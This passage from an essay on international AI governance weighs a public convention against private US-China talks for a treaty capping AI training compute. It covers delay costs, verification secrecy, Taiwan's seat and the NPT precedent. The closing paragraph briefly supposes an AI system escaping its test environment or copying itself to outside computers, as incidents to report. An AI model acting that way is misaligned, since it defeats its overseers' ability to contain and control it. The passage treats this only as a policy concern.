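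Diplomats would find it harder to give an agreement public legitimacy. Stopping companies from building more powerful AI would cost investors a lot of money and deny patients some useful discoveries. People might accept those sacrifices more readily if they had watched delegates argue about them in public than if two governments announced them after a private meeting. Public acceptance matters most in the United States, where the next president could abandon the agreement.

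### What would it cost?

The first drawback of a convention is the time it takes. If the threefold annual improvement in training efficiency cited by Scher and colleagues continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP equally strict, the drafters would have to lower it to about 10²³ FLOP.

| Years of negotiation | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth today | Cap needed to stay equally strict |
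|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

To stay as strict after five years, the cap would have to fall below the level at which the draft now requires approval. Ordinary treaties can take that long too, as the missile negotiations did. But before serious bargaining can start at a convention, enabling acts have to be passed, delegates chosen and many of them taught the subject. That could easily take a year.

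Governments would also lose some control over what their delegates revealed and agreed to. Inspectors need to know roughly where the chips are and how an owner might disguise their use, and neither government would discuss that in front of a hundred delegations. Scher and colleagues accept that their own verification system could leak sensitive information.

Seating Taiwan at a convention would be particularly difficult. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agreement that tracks chips needs its cooperation, but China claims the island and would almost certainly reject delegates who sat as representatives of a state. Taiwan could instead take part under another status, as it does in the World Trade Organization, which it joined as a "separate customs territory". But a dispute over its seat could take weeks before a convention discussed AI, while two governments negotiating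 privately could postpone the question of Taiwan's role.

The worst outcome would be a finished charter that the United States or China rejected. Other countries would have spent years on it, and a government that had refused publicly could find it harder to make concessions later in private, because it would seem to be giving in.

### Letting the two powers go first

Combining a convention with ordinary negotiation could avoid some of these problems. The United States and China would first negotiate the core of the charter in private, including the limit on training, the inspections and the response to a violation. They would then invite other countries to a convention with a fixed term and a mandate to write the rest, which would cover membership, funding, the sharing of benefits and how to amend the charter. Delegates could propose changes to the core, but both powers would have to agree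 to them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in roughly this way, though diplomats negotiated it without a convention. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Over the following months smaller states obtained changes that mattered to them, including a stronger promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, less than a year after the two countries submitted their drafts, and took effect in 1970.

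However, the nuclear powers wrote a treaty that mostly restricted other countries. They kept their weapons and promised only vaguely to disarm. A core AI agreement would have to restrain mainly the countries writing it. If the two powers instead used it to protect their lead, by keeping their best models and denying chips to everyone else, other governments would have good reason to stay away from the convention or join a rival body.

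Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two powers could therefore begin by themselves, but in the second stage the convention would have to bring in the other countries with chips and skilled researchers within about two years. That is feasible for a convention with a narrow mandate and a core that already works, but would be very difficult for one that had to settle everything.

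This plan depends on a core that the United States and China have not started to write. They could begin modestly by agreeing on which incidents each must report through the new channel. The first might be an AI system escaping its test environment or copying itself to outside computers, since reporting either would not require a government to reveal how it had trained the model. Such an agreement would also show whether each government would tell the other about an embarrassing failure before a treaty obliged it to.
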